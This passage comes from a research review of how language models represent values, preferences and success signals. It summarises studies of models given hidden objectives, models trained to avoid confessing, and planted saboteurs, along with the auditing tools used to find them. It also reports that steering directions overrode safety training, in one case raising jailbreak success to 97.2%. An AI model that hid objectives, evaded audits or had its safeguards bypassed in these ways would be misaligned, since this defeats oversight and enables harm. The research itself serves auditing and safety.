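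When the layers grew from two units to five, the typical number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Networks that had to learn several functions at once had fewer interpretations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. This might make the problem of multiple interpretations milder in language models, which learn a vast number of tasks. However, the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 working circuits.

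*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports a more radical result about causal abstraction, a standard way of testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. Researchers look for a map between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. If patching the activations for a variable always has the same effect as changing that variable in the algorithm, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm. They usually consider only linear maps, which give each variable its own set of directions.

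Sutter and colleagues proved that if any reversible map is allowed, almost any algorithm for a task fits any network that does the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer's activations preserve all information about the input, and that some pattern of activations in each layer could produce every possible output. The map can then in effect run the algorithm itself, by recovering the input, calculating what the algorithm would do with it, and choosing activations that make the network output that answer.

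This also happens in practice. For the task with Mary and John, complicated maps matched a simple algorithm to language models with 100% accuracy even when the models' weights were random. Linear maps came close to 100% only after the models had learned the task. Restricting the maps to linear ones therefore solves the problem, but it assumes that networks store the information they use in linear form. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a counterexample in a large pretrained language model, though researchers had found one in small recurrent networks.

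These results matter for anyone who claims to have found a network's decision rule. Suppose each of an assistant's options is either honest or dishonest, and either helpful or unhelpful. One rule gives an option two points for honesty and one for helpfulness, then picks the option with the most points. Another picks the more honest option and considers helpfulness only to break ties. The rules agree on every pair of options, but only the points rule uses a common scale, and only under that rule could a great deal of helpfulness outweigh honesty.

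A team that has matched the points rule to a network would therefore have to show that the tie-breaking rule does not match it equally well. The team could triple the network's signal for helpfulness and see whether a helpful, dishonest option now beats an unhelpful, honest one. But tripling the signal puts the network in a state it might never reach on its own, so the team would also have to make sure that the change had not activated a dormant pathway.

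Méloux and colleagues suggest that having many explanations may not matter if each helps predict or control the network. But it would matter for the two office assistants, because their behaviour differs only in situations nobody has tested.

### Searching for a hidden objective

One way to test these methods is to hide an objective in a model and ask people to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues set such a challenge, using a hidden objective like that of the chocolate-adding model described earlier. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), training gave the model 52 false beliefs about what AI scoring systems prefer. Teams of researchers identified the objective, partly by looking at which sparse autoencoder features were active.

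Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes the same challenge with AI agents as the investigators. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools succeeded 13% of the time. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The interpretability tools and the data search were both essential. Anthropic had also used this challenge to develop the agents, so the success rates may not be representative.

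*Diff Mining* looks for words that a model favours more after the extra training than before. On an open copy of the model with the hidden objective, it found words, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language), related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

Results for internal tools were less encouraging in a larger successor study, *AuditBench* (2026). Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secretly favouring a country or opposing AI regulation. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made up to ten guesses per attempt. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which had another AI write varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Some models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and had then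 been trained on examples of how to avoid confessing. On these models, internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on similar models that had learned from demonstrations. Steering models towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%.

An investigator can discover a hidden objective without locating it inside the network. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI agent correctly identified three saboteurs among five models, mostly by reading transcripts of their behaviour. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, yet the agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one of them.

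### Why planted objectives may be easier to find

Researchers usually plant an objective by giving a finished model extra training on a narrow subject. They can then compare the model before and after this training, and most of the difference will concern that subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found traces of the narrow training in the activations of 33 models, even on seemingly unrelated text. These traces were much stronger than those left by ordinary chat training. Values acquired in ordinary training develop alongside thousands of other traits, and researchers have no otherwise identical model without those values to compare.

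Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method affects how easily a quirk can be found inside a model. They used seven methods to give models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The quirk was still much easier to find inside some models than others. It was often harder to find when the researchers had mixed it into the model's normal training, and usually much harder when the model had learned it by imitating another model's answers. Since these models had only about a billion parameters, the sizes of the effects may not carry over to large models.

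*How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a model with a planted behaviour should also keep its general abilities and produce natural text and activations. Marks and colleagues had measured only how strongly their model showed its planted behaviour, so its hidden objective may have been unusually easy to notice.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested tools that examine a model's internals on behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts when two numbers had the misleading names "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". An AI agent had to predict whether changes like this one would alter a model's behaviour. Three of these tools, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve its predictions, although they had worked on planted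 behaviours.

The tools' output usually included both the behaviour and the feature that caused it, but almost never connected them. One tool describes activations in plain English, and its descriptions included the causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where there was one. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the agent use patching or steering, because either could have given it the answer directly. Their result is therefore evidence against inferring causes by reading activations, but it does not show how well interventions work on behaviour that arises naturally.

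## Internal signals of how good things are

Steering has worked better when researchers looked for a general signal of how good or bad things are than when they looked for a particular hidden objective. If a language model used one such signal to compare all its options, it would have a common scale, which is one candidate for a central decision-maker. Raising the signal for an option should then make the model choose it more often.

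"Good" can refer to several quantities that are easy to confuse. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a phishing e-mail, which tricks people into giving away their passwords:

| Quantity | In the phishing example |
|---|---|
| Expected success | How likely the draft is to do what the user asked |
| Reward received | The score that a training program gives the finished answer |
| Liking for a task | Whether the chatbot would choose this task over another |
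| Judging something good | Whether the chatbot rates phishing as right or wrong |

The chatbot might be very likely to succeed at writing the phishing e-mail, but still get a low score for it, prefer almost any other task, and rate phishing as wrong.

### Expected success

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a direction in the open model Qwen3-8B that tracks how likely the model's current approach is to achieve its goal. They needed text in which this likelihood changes at a known point, so they had Claude write 300 conversations about a guessing game. In each game, a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as containing a dash, and learns only whether each attempt scored +1 or −1. Eventually the player works out the criterion and from then on meets it on the first try.

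Suppose that a player who has just worked out the criterion writes "The train was late – so we walked home." The attempt has not succeeded before the dash, but it has succeeded after it. Jiang and colleagues recorded Qwen's activations on the first paragraph after each discovery, and subtracted the average before the successful token from the average after it. The value axis is the mean of these differences over all the conversations $C$:

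$$\mathbf{v}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\left(\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{\,c}_{\text{after}}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{\,c}_{\text{before}}\right)$$

Their reading for any other text was the cosine similarity between $\mathbf{v}$ and each token's activations, averaged over the tokens. For 25 criteria they had not used to build the axis, a token after the success had a higher reading than one before it more than 95% of the time.

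A direction built this way might only distinguish the later part of a paragraph from the earlier part, so the researchers tested it on different material. They had Qwen answer 455 math competition questions and then asked it whether its answer was correct. The reading along the direction was higher when they filled in "yes" than "no". When they asked whether the answer was incorrect, the pattern reversed, so the direction does not simply respond to the word "yes". The reading also dropped just before Qwen wrote something like "Wait" and changed its approach. On 225 programming problems, correct code tended to get higher readings than corrupted code, though the difference was smaller when the corruption was a subtle bug.

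Steering had the effects expected from a signal of success. Adding the direction made Qwen more likely to predict that an unfinished solution would be correct, and less likely to backtrack. Qwen also wrote shorter programs with fewer comments. Subtracting the direction produced more backtracking and long, rambling comments. The signal therefore influences whether the model persists or changes course, which is an important part of controlling a long task, but it does not determine which new approach the model tries.

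Training can also change what raises the signal. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of Qwen to pick a particular word, such as "accordion", from lists of unrelated words. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. After training, the copies chose their word 88% of the time, up from 27%. The researchers also measured the signal with each word filled in as the model's answer. The preferred word had the highest reading in 36% of lists, up from 21%. Copies asked to use their preferred word when naming things in a program wrote fewer comments, as they did when the researchers steered them towards high value.

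Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, tried to locate expected success more narrowly. They looked for it in "neurons", by which they mean individual slots of the residual stream, not units in an MLP layer. For a model that is partway through an answer, they define value as

$$V(s_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[r(s_T)\mid s_t\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the text so far, $s_T$ is the finished text, and $r$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. If the model would go on to finish a half-written solution correctly in seven attempts out of ten, the value is 0.7.

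The researchers trained a small network to predict this value from a layer's activations, then removed the inputs it relied on least. It predicted the value about as well with fewer than 1% of the inputs, which they call value neurons. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, they set the top 1% of neurons to zero in one early layer at a time. The model's accuracy on math problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%, and to 1.2% for one layer. Zeroing the same number of random neurons left the average at 74.6%. In another test, zeroing value neurons greatly impaired reasoning but had little effect on factual recall.

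Xu and colleagues checked whether they kept finding the same slots by measuring the overlap between sets of value neurons. They divided the number of slots in both sets by the number in at least one. Two random sets that each contain 1% of the slots would overlap by about 0.5% on average. Value neurons from different datasets, and from two models trained from the same base, overlapped more than expected by chance. Value neurons overlapped only 0.7% with the slots most useful for predicting the next token, so the method was not just picking out slots that are useful for everything.

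The ablation results are harder to interpret. An estimate of success should help a model notice its mistakes, but it is not obvious why losing that estimate would leave the model with almost no correct answers. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and mention that the selected slots may have unusually large activations. Zeroing them could then disrupt reasoning regardless of what they represent.

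They also found "dopamine neurons", which track changes in expected success from one paragraph to the next. For example, if the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the change is +0.5. In their examples, one neuron's activation peaked when the model found a crucial step and dipped when it made a logical error. Like the brain cells they are named after, these neurons respond to outcomes that differ from what was expected. Despite the name "reward subsystem", both groups of neurons concern predictions about whether the answer will be right, not a reward the model has already received.

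### Reward in a maze of emoji

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, studied reward more directly by training language models to move through mazes made of emoji. Reaching one emoji, such as a ruler, brought a reward, and reaching another, such as a card index, brought a punishment. The researchers chose emoji with similar emotional associations and got the same effects when they swapped the rewarded and punished emoji.

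They then extracted one vector from the activations for moves that led to reward and another for moves that led to punishment. The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions. The punishment vector made words about failure and impossibility more likely, and it aligned with the models' representations of negative emotions. (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues had found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026.) Steering with the punishment vector made models describe themselves more negatively, backtrack excessively, express uncertainty and refuse requests. The reward vector had the opposite effects.

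Steering with these vectors also worked in models that had never seen the maze, so the training had connected the maze to a direction the models already had rather than creating a new reward signal. Han and colleagues call this direction a functional welfare axis. They think it represents whether things are going well or badly for the system, given what it is trying to achieve, but they don't claim that the system feels anything. *desiderata for functional welfare experiments on llms* gives another possible sign of functional welfare. Gemma 3 behaves as if it is increasingly frustrated when its answers are repeatedly rejected.

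The axis is more like a signal of success than a signal of reward. It was present before the maze gave any rewards, so it is not a record of them. Most of the effects also appeared when the researchers taught models the maze with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples and receives no reward. And the axis distinguished correct from incorrect answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions, even among answers the model gave with similar confidence. Han saw no sign outside the maze that the models came to like the rewarded emoji, though nobody has tested this rigorously.

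### Liking for a task

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied which tasks Google's Gemma-3-27B prefers to do. They gave the model two tasks at a time from a pool of 6,000, which included mathematics problems, requests for stories, and harmful requests, and had it choose one to complete. They fitted a utility to each task, as Mazeika and colleagues had done for outcomes, then trained a linear probe to predict each task's utility from the model's activations at the end of a message that contained only that task.

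The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the utilities on new tasks, where 1 would be perfect, and 0.83 on topics left out of its training. A probe trained on a separate model's representation of what each text was about did worse. Gemma's activations therefore carry more information about its preferences than a description of the task alone.

The researchers next tested whether the probe's direction affects choices. They added it to the activations for one task's tokens and subtracted it from the activations for the other task's tokens. Depending on the strength and sign, Gemma chose the first task from 1% to 99% of the time. A random direction of the same strength had no effect. The method worked whether both tasks were harmless, both were harmful, or one was harmless and the other harmful.

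This is much better evidence for a common scale than Mazeika and colleagues' probes, because changing one signal changed choices between very different tasks. Changing the signal can also override safety training. When the researchers added a version of the direction to every token, Gemma complied with 65% of harmful requests, up from 0%.

However, Gemma can choose without this direction. Removing it changed only 1% to 2% of choices, while removing a random direction changed about 3% to 25%. Other signals may compensate when it is removed, or steering may work through a pathway that normally contributes little. Gilg and colleagues also found several other directions that predicted preferences on familiar topics, though only the original one worked well on new topics. They claim only that at least one direction for preferences exists.

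Another of their experiments suggests where the choice takes place. Steering the tasks' own tokens worked best in layers 17 to 26. The researchers then showed Gemma the same two tasks in the opposite order and copied its activations at the end of the message into the original run. Copying them at a single layer between 28 and 34 reversed the choice more than half the time, but copying them at layer 35 had almost no effect. Gemma seems to evaluate the tasks, store a choice at the end of the message, and then read that choice when it starts to answer.

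When the two runs contained entirely different tasks, copying the end-of-message activations at all layers still reversed the choice about 31% of the time. Part of what Gemma stores is therefore just whether to take the first task or the second. The choice is stored in an identifiable place, but that place may only receive the result of a competition elsewhere, as the next-move channels do in the Sokoban network.

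### One direction for different characters

Gemma's preferences depend on its persona, the character it is playing. By default it plays a helpful assistant, and the researchers trained the probe on that character's choices. They then told Gemma to play a villain who enjoys cruelty. If the direction represented only the assistant's preferences, harmful tasks should still have scored low on it.

Messages in which the assistant fulfilled a harmful request scored 4.52 points lower on average than matching messages in which it fulfilled a harmless one. For the villain, the harmful messages scored 1.15 points higher. The probe that used a separate model's description of the text did not show this reversal.

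Other results suggest that the characters share part of a signal. The assistant's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the villain's, so a probe that only predicted the assistant's preferences should have predicted the villain's badly, but its predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with the villain's utilities. Steering with the same direction also worked for all six characters tested, changing the probability of choosing a task from about 5% to about 95% on average. In open conversation, adding the direction made the villain more evil but had no measurable effect on how evil the assistant was.

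The scale is not always shared. When Gilg and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, to be a sadist instead of merely telling it to act like one, a probe from the ordinary model had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's preferences. Probes predicted Qwen's preferences more accurately than Gemma's, but in a small pilot test, steering moved Qwen's choices by at most 17 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma, even when the steering was much stronger. Qwen's mixture-of-experts design may explain this, but the evidence for a shared scale that affects choices still comes mostly from one model.

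### Judging something good

Models can also rate things as good without having to choose between them. In 2025, researchers reported a "Valence-Assent Axis" in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Valence is how good or bad something is, and assent is acceptance of a claim as true. According to Gilg and colleagues, the researchers found the axis using activations recorded while the model stated value judgements. Steering along it changed the model's answers about value, about the sentiment of a text, and about whether claims were true. It also led the model to justify whichever judgement the steering favoured, even if this made it less accurate.

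Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether models separate different kinds of good. They took 17 sentences about actions that ranged from very immoral to very moral, and wrote four versions of each with different numbers of grammatical errors. Another set of sentences mentioned objects at different prices, such as a cheap or an expensive watch on a nurse's wrist. People separated morality from grammar, with a correlation of only 0.05 between their average ratings of the two.

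For Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation was 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model rated the grammar of a faultless sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop at −3.77, and that of a sentence about paying for clean water projects at 9.29. Its ratings of economic value had a correlation of 0.73 with morality and at most 0.30 with actual prices. The closed models in the study did not confuse morality with grammar, but morality affected the economic ratings of some, including GPT-5.4 nano.

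The influence went mainly in one direction, since grammatical errors and prices barely affected moral ratings. To look for the cause in the activations, Cho and colleagues computed a vector for each kind of good by subtracting the average activations for bad examples from those for good ones. In one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, readings along the moral and grammatical vectors had a correlation of 0.75. Readings for moral and economic good had a positive correlation in an early layer but one of −0.80 in a middle layer, so the two cannot be a single signal that stays the same throughout the network.

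The researchers then reversed the moral component of the activations while the model gave its ratings. Its grammar ratings became more accurate, and the correlation between its economic ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55. If the model used one signal for every kind of good, reversing that signal should have made these ratings worse. The result fits better with separate signals that interfere with one another. But removing the moral component did not give reliable results, and it is unclear why reversing it worked better. The overlap also appeared in models without chat training.

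### Trading points for pain and pleasure

In people, pleasure and pain may serve as a common currency for settling conflicts between motives. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, tested whether language models behave as if they had such a currency. The models played a game for points and were told that some choices would also bring pain or pleasure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and two other models each traded points against pain, pleasure or both, with most responses no longer maximising points once the pain or pleasure was intense enough. Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided pain however mild it was.

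Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, examined what happens inside Gemma-2-9B when it plays a game in which it picks 1, 2 or 3 and gets that many points. In some prompts picking 3 also brings pain, and in others picking 2 also brings pleasure. The intensity is given as either a number from 1 to 10 or a description such as "mild".

| Added consequence | Picked 2 | Picked 3 |
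|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| Pain for picking 3, as a number | 99.2% | 0% |
| Pain for picking 3, in words | 98.5% | 0.5% |
| Pleasure for picking 2, as a number | 97.8% | 0.8% |
| Pleasure for picking 2, in words | 0.25% | 99.25% |

With 50 trials at each intensity, these totals imply that Gemma usually gave up a point for pleasure rated 1 out of 10 but almost never for pleasure described as "exhilarating". This is hard to reconcile with a consistent scale, unless the model treats any number as more intense than any description.

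A probe perfectly distinguished the pain prompts from the pleasure prompts, even in the earliest layers. This is weak evidence of anything like a pain signal, because a classifier that only counted words also did much better than chance. Steering from pain towards pleasure at one late site raised the probability of picking 2 rather than 3 from about 78% to 90%, and steering the other way lowered it to 42%. But this required very large changes to the activations, and in one layer steering had the opposite effect.

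Removing the direction lowered the probability only from about 78% to 75%, and no single attention head had much influence. Bianco and Shiller conclude that the mechanism is probably distributed and partly redundant, rather than controlled by a single "valence unit". They examined only the first 16 of the model's 42 layers, so later layers could contain a more important signal.

### One signal or several

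Since most of these directions come from different models with different coordinates, researchers cannot simply measure the angles between them. Even within one model, angles can mislead. If two units always hold the same number, a probe that reads only the first is at right angles to one that reads only the second, yet their readings always agree. In Gemma, probes for different characters had an average cosine of 0.09, close to a right angle, although each predicted the other characters' preferences to some extent.

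Jiang and colleagues provide the best comparison within a single model. They built a second direction in Qwen3-8B, the boundary axis, which contrasts the player's next paragraph after the first +1 with the paragraph that earned that +1. They think this axis represents how good something is in general, or how likely it is to win the user's approval.

In the copies that had learned to prefer a word, that word's readings on the boundary axis rose in both the user's list and the model's answer, while its readings on the value axis rose only in the answer. The researchers then steered the original Qwen on the word's tokens in the list, before the model had chosen. Adding the boundary axis raised the rate at which it chose the word from 37.7% to 44.1%, but adding the value axis did not raise it. Expected success and the goodness of an option are therefore at least partly separate in this model.

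Some of the other signals look more alike. Steering along either the maze study's welfare axis or the value axis affects confidence and backtracking, so both may involve the same general sense of how a task is going. Gemma's signal for liking also distinguishes true statements from false ones, which resembles the Valence-Assent Axis. But when Gemma played a compulsive liar, false statements scored higher, so the signal seems to represent which statement the character would favour. An honest character would usually favour the true one.

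*AI Wellbeing* (2026) used several independent measures of how well things seem to be going for a model, and found that they agree more in larger models. This agreement could come from a single signal or from separate signals that respond to the same events. For example, if a model usually likes the tasks it does well, liking and expected success would be correlated even if the model represented them separately. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to give the model tasks that it does well but dislikes.

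The evidence so far favours several overlapping signals over a single scale for everything. Gemma-3-27B's signal for liking comes closest to a common scale, because it affects choices between many kinds of task. But like the signals for juice in monkeys' brains, it is not a central decision-maker by itself.

### Why a value estimate is not a value

A signal of expected success indicates how well things are going, but not what counts as success. Similarly, someone who hears only the calls of "warmer" and "colder" in the children's game of hot and cold can tell how well the search is going but not what the hidden object is. In Xu and colleagues' definition, the value depends on $r$, the rule for what counts as success, and different rules can give the same value.

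Suppose that two chatbots answer customers' questions for a software company. One has the goal of getting customers to renew their subscriptions, and the other has the goal of giving them accurate advice. Their internal estimates of success might be:

| Customer's question | Renewal chatbot | Advice chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| "Does your product do what I need?" (It does.) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "Would a cheaper product do?" (It would.) | 0.3 | 0.8 |

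Only the second question lets researchers tell the goals apart. It could do so even if the renewal chatbot gave honest advice during the test and its answers showed no sign of its low value estimate. A value estimate can therefore be useful evidence about a goal, but researchers have to think of a situation in which the possible goals favor different outcomes, as they did with the two office assistants.

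Real readings are also less clear than these. The copies of Qwen that had learned to prefer a word chose it 88% of the time, but that word had the highest reading in only 36% of lists. Guessing the preferred word from one list's readings would therefore usually give the wrong answer, although readings from many lists might reveal the right one. Jiang and colleagues also found low readings for the question "is Taiwan China?", but only after chat training. This might be because the model expects to answer badly, or because training made it reluctant to discuss politics.

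Changing the estimate does not change the goal either. If researchers raised the renewal chatbot's estimate after the second question, it might become more confident in its current approach, but it would still try to get a renewal. Similarly, when Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma's villain with the direction for liking, the character became more evil, not more helpful.

The villain and the assistant share much of this direction but want very different things, so the difference between their values must lie largely in whatever determines which tasks raise the signal. For characters that exist only because of a prompt, that includes the prompt and how the network processes it. Finding the direction does not locate these factors, which could be spread across much of the network.

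## Named values and character traits as directions

A character's likes depend on its values, and many researchers have looked for a separate direction for each value, such as benevolence or security.

### Subtracting two averages

The usual method needs one set of texts that express the value and another set that do not. Researchers run a model on both, average its activations over each set, and subtract:

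$$\mathbf{v}=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{r\in E}\bar{\mathbf{a}}(r)-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{r\in N}\bar{\mathbf{a}}(r)$$

Here $E$ is the set of texts that express the value, $N$ is the set of texts that do not, and $\bar{\mathbf{a}}(r)$ is the model's average activation over the tokens of text $r$.

Suppose that one unit responds to kindness and another to formal language, and that researchers use these four texts:

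| Text | Expresses benevolence | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| An offer to look after a neighbour's dog | Yes | (2, 1) |
| A charity's letter of thanks | Yes | (4, 3) |
| A shop's returns policy | No | (1, 2) |
| Chat about a football match | No | (1, 0) |

The averages are (3, 2) and (1, 1), so the direction for benevolence is their difference, (2, 1). It includes some formality, because the benevolent texts happened to be more formal. A kind but casual note with activations (2, 0) gets a reading of 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4, and a tax demand with activations (0, 4) gets the same reading, 2 × 0 + 1 × 4 = 4. Using thousands of texts would average out accidental differences, but not a difference that regularly accompanies the value.

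Researchers can also use such a direction to steer a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of language models, distinguishes steering from localisation, the search for where a model represents something.

Many of these studies take their list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who proposed ten that people hold across cultures: achievement, benevolence, conformity, hedonism, power, security, self-direction, stimulation, tradition and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare). Schwartz arranged them in a circle, with compatible values, such as benevolence and universalism, next to each other and values that tend to conflict, such as benevolence and achievement, on opposite sides. Researchers can therefore check whether a model's directions for these values have the same arrangement.

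### Values with and without an instruction

A model might express the value of security because its training made it cautious, or because a user told it to put security first. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026; a different team from the one that used emoji mazes) tested whether the same mechanism produces both. They collected 26,334 opening questions from real conversations with chatbots. The models answered them once with no instruction and once with an instruction to prioritise a value. Another model sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value, and the researchers computed one direction from the unprompted answers and one from the prompted answers.

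For each of Schwartz's ten values, the two directions overlapped but were not identical. To see what each contained on its own, the researchers removed the part of each direction that lay along the other. For example, if the unprompted direction were (2, 1) and the prompted one (3, 0), they would subtract (2, 0) from the unprompted direction, leaving (0, 1).

They then steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with all four directions and gave it Schwartz's own questionnaire, which describes people and asks how similar the respondent is to them. These are the average changes in score across the ten values and five languages:

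| Direction added | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free answers (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Unprompted remainder | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted remainder | +1.62 | +0.52 |

The directions came from English text but also worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, which suggests that they represent more than English vocabulary. The part that the two directions share seems to represent what the value means. Han and colleagues plotted the shared parts for all ten values and found that they formed groups that matched Schwartz's circle fairly well, while the parts that differed did not form such groups.

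The researchers also looked for "value neurons", MLP neurons whose output vectors lie close to these directions. Many neurons close to the shared part of a direction responded to abstract ideas. For security, the most active ones responded to institutional risk and safety. Some neurons will always be closest to any given direction, even a meaningless one, so finding such neurons is weak evidence that a value is located in them. When the researchers multiplied the activations of the selected neurons, the model expressed the value more. This is better evidence, but it shows only that the neurons can promote a value, not that the value would disappear without them.

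The remainders had different effects. Steering with the unprompted direction produced more varied answers than steering with the prompted one. For achievement, the model's most frequent words included "work" and "project" with the unprompted direction, and "achievement" and "goals" with the prompted one.

For each of the ten values, the researchers subtracted the unprompted direction from the prompted one. The ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.48, so they share a component that has little to do with any of the values. Adding the average difference to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from 13.3% to 97.2% on one set of requests. Adding it also made models better at following an instruction about grammatical gender in translations. So a direction for security that comes from instructed answers is partly a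 direction for following instructions.

### From abstract ideas to decisions

A direction for a value should also detect that value in situations that never mention it. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this on six open models with ten values they chose, including curiosity, courage, equality and patriotism. They trained probes only on abstract discussions of each value, using another model's scores for how relevant each word was to the value. They then applied the probes to stories and to reasoning about decisions. In one story, children find a hidden diary and spend hours deciphering it, but the word "curiosity" never appears. The probe for the matching value gave higher readings than the other probes on all three kinds of text.

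Steering along a probe's direction changed whether a model judged a story to be relevant to the value and which of two actions it chose, such as searching for treasure or going home safely. It did not change the model's judgements about abstract discussions of the value. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model's abstract ideas of values may be stable anchors. But nearly all the abstract texts were clearly relevant or clearly irrelevant, and the researchers had excluded such clear-cut cases from the stories and decisions. Steering of the same strength might have been too weak to reverse an obvious answer.

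The transfer from definitions to stories shows that these models recognise values in unfamiliar forms. A model could do that for a value it does not hold, as a historian can recognise patriotism in a speech without being patriotic. The effect on choices is more relevant to whether a model holds a value, but a model with more "curiosity" in its activations may pick the treasure only because that option now fits the theme of curiosity.

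### Which of two values wins

In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) studied requests that bring two values into conflict. For example, a request for help removing a wasp nest without a professional sets helpfulness against avoiding harm. A judge model gave each answer a score from 0 to 100 for how well it preserved each value, and Che and Wu looked for a direction that predicted the difference between the two scores.

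They wanted to know whether different conflicts share an internal structure. If they do, researchers should be able to work out the direction for a new conflict from others. In the simplest version, all conflicts share one axis $\mathbf{a}$, and each value $i$ has a number $\lambda_i$, its loading on that axis. The predicted margin by which value $i$ beats value $j$ is

$$m_{ij}=(\lambda_i-\lambda_j)\,(\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{h})$$

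where $\mathbf{h}$ is the model's activations. Suppose that honesty's loading is 0.8 higher than helpfulness's, and privacy's is 0.5 higher than helpfulness's. Then honesty's must be 0.3 higher than privacy's, although nobody has collected examples of honesty conflicting with privacy. If the reading along the axis is 2, the formula predicts that honesty will beat privacy by 0.6. If it is −2, privacy wins by the same margin, and helpfulness beats both. The loadings are therefore not a fixed ranking of what the model cares about, because the outcome also depends on its activations at the time.

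Across five models, directions composed in this way predicted the outcomes of conflicts moderately well, with average scores between 0.69 and 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Steering gave clearer results. In Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers pushed the activations towards one value and then towards the other, and measured how much the judge's margin changed. Across eight pairs of values, it changed by an average of 42.8 points with composed directions, 59.0 with directions that used examples of the pair itself, and 3.2 with random directions.

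The single axis on which values trade off seems mainly to contrast giving users what they want with holding back, so it may not be the common scale that a central decision-maker might use. The method worked best when one of the values was helpfulness or the user's autonomy, and worst for conflicts between protective values such as honesty, fairness and privacy. In one test it ranked honesty and privacy in the wrong order. The axis is more than a signal for refusing, though, since most of its predictive power remained after the researchers removed a direction for refusal.

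Che and Wu could also predict the outcome before the model wrote its first word. With some examples of the same conflict to learn from, their predictions from the model's activations scored 0.79 to 0.88, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for a classifier that saw only the text. So the activations already carry information about how the model will settle the conflict, but these scores don't show which parts of the network settle it.

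### A value or only its topic

A sermon in praise of charity and a speech against it are both about benevolence. A direction that responds equally to both represents a topic. To represent one of the model's values, it would have to distinguish them and push the model towards benevolent actions even when nobody mentions benevolence. Most methods for finding value directions compare texts that express a value with texts that are neutral about it, so the topic differs along with the attitude.

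*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether steering vectors capture the structure of human values or rely on shortcuts that happen to produce the right answers. It uses an expanded version of Schwartz's circle, with 20 values spaced 18 degrees apart. If the vectors matched the circle, those for neighbouring values would have a cosine similarity of cos 18°, or about 0.95, those a quarter of the circle apart would have 0, and opposites would have −1. The paper measures how closely the vectors in the open model Qwen3.5-9B follow this pattern.

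They compared vectors that come from differences in activations with vectors that a training algorithm adjusts until the model gives the desired answers. These are the rank correlations with Schwartz's theory, before and after the model's training to follow instructions:

| Source of the vectors | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Activations without any steering | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Difference between two averages | 0.46 | 0.24 |
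| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Training towards the desired answers (three methods) | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

Vectors computed from differences in activations and trained vectors steered the model towards a chosen value about equally well. Steering with the first kind also tended to strengthen compatible values and weaken opposing ones, but the side effects of the trained vectors followed no such pattern. Similarly, patching GPT-2 along a dormant direction could change its answer. Successful steering is therefore poor evidence that researchers have found the model's representation of a value.

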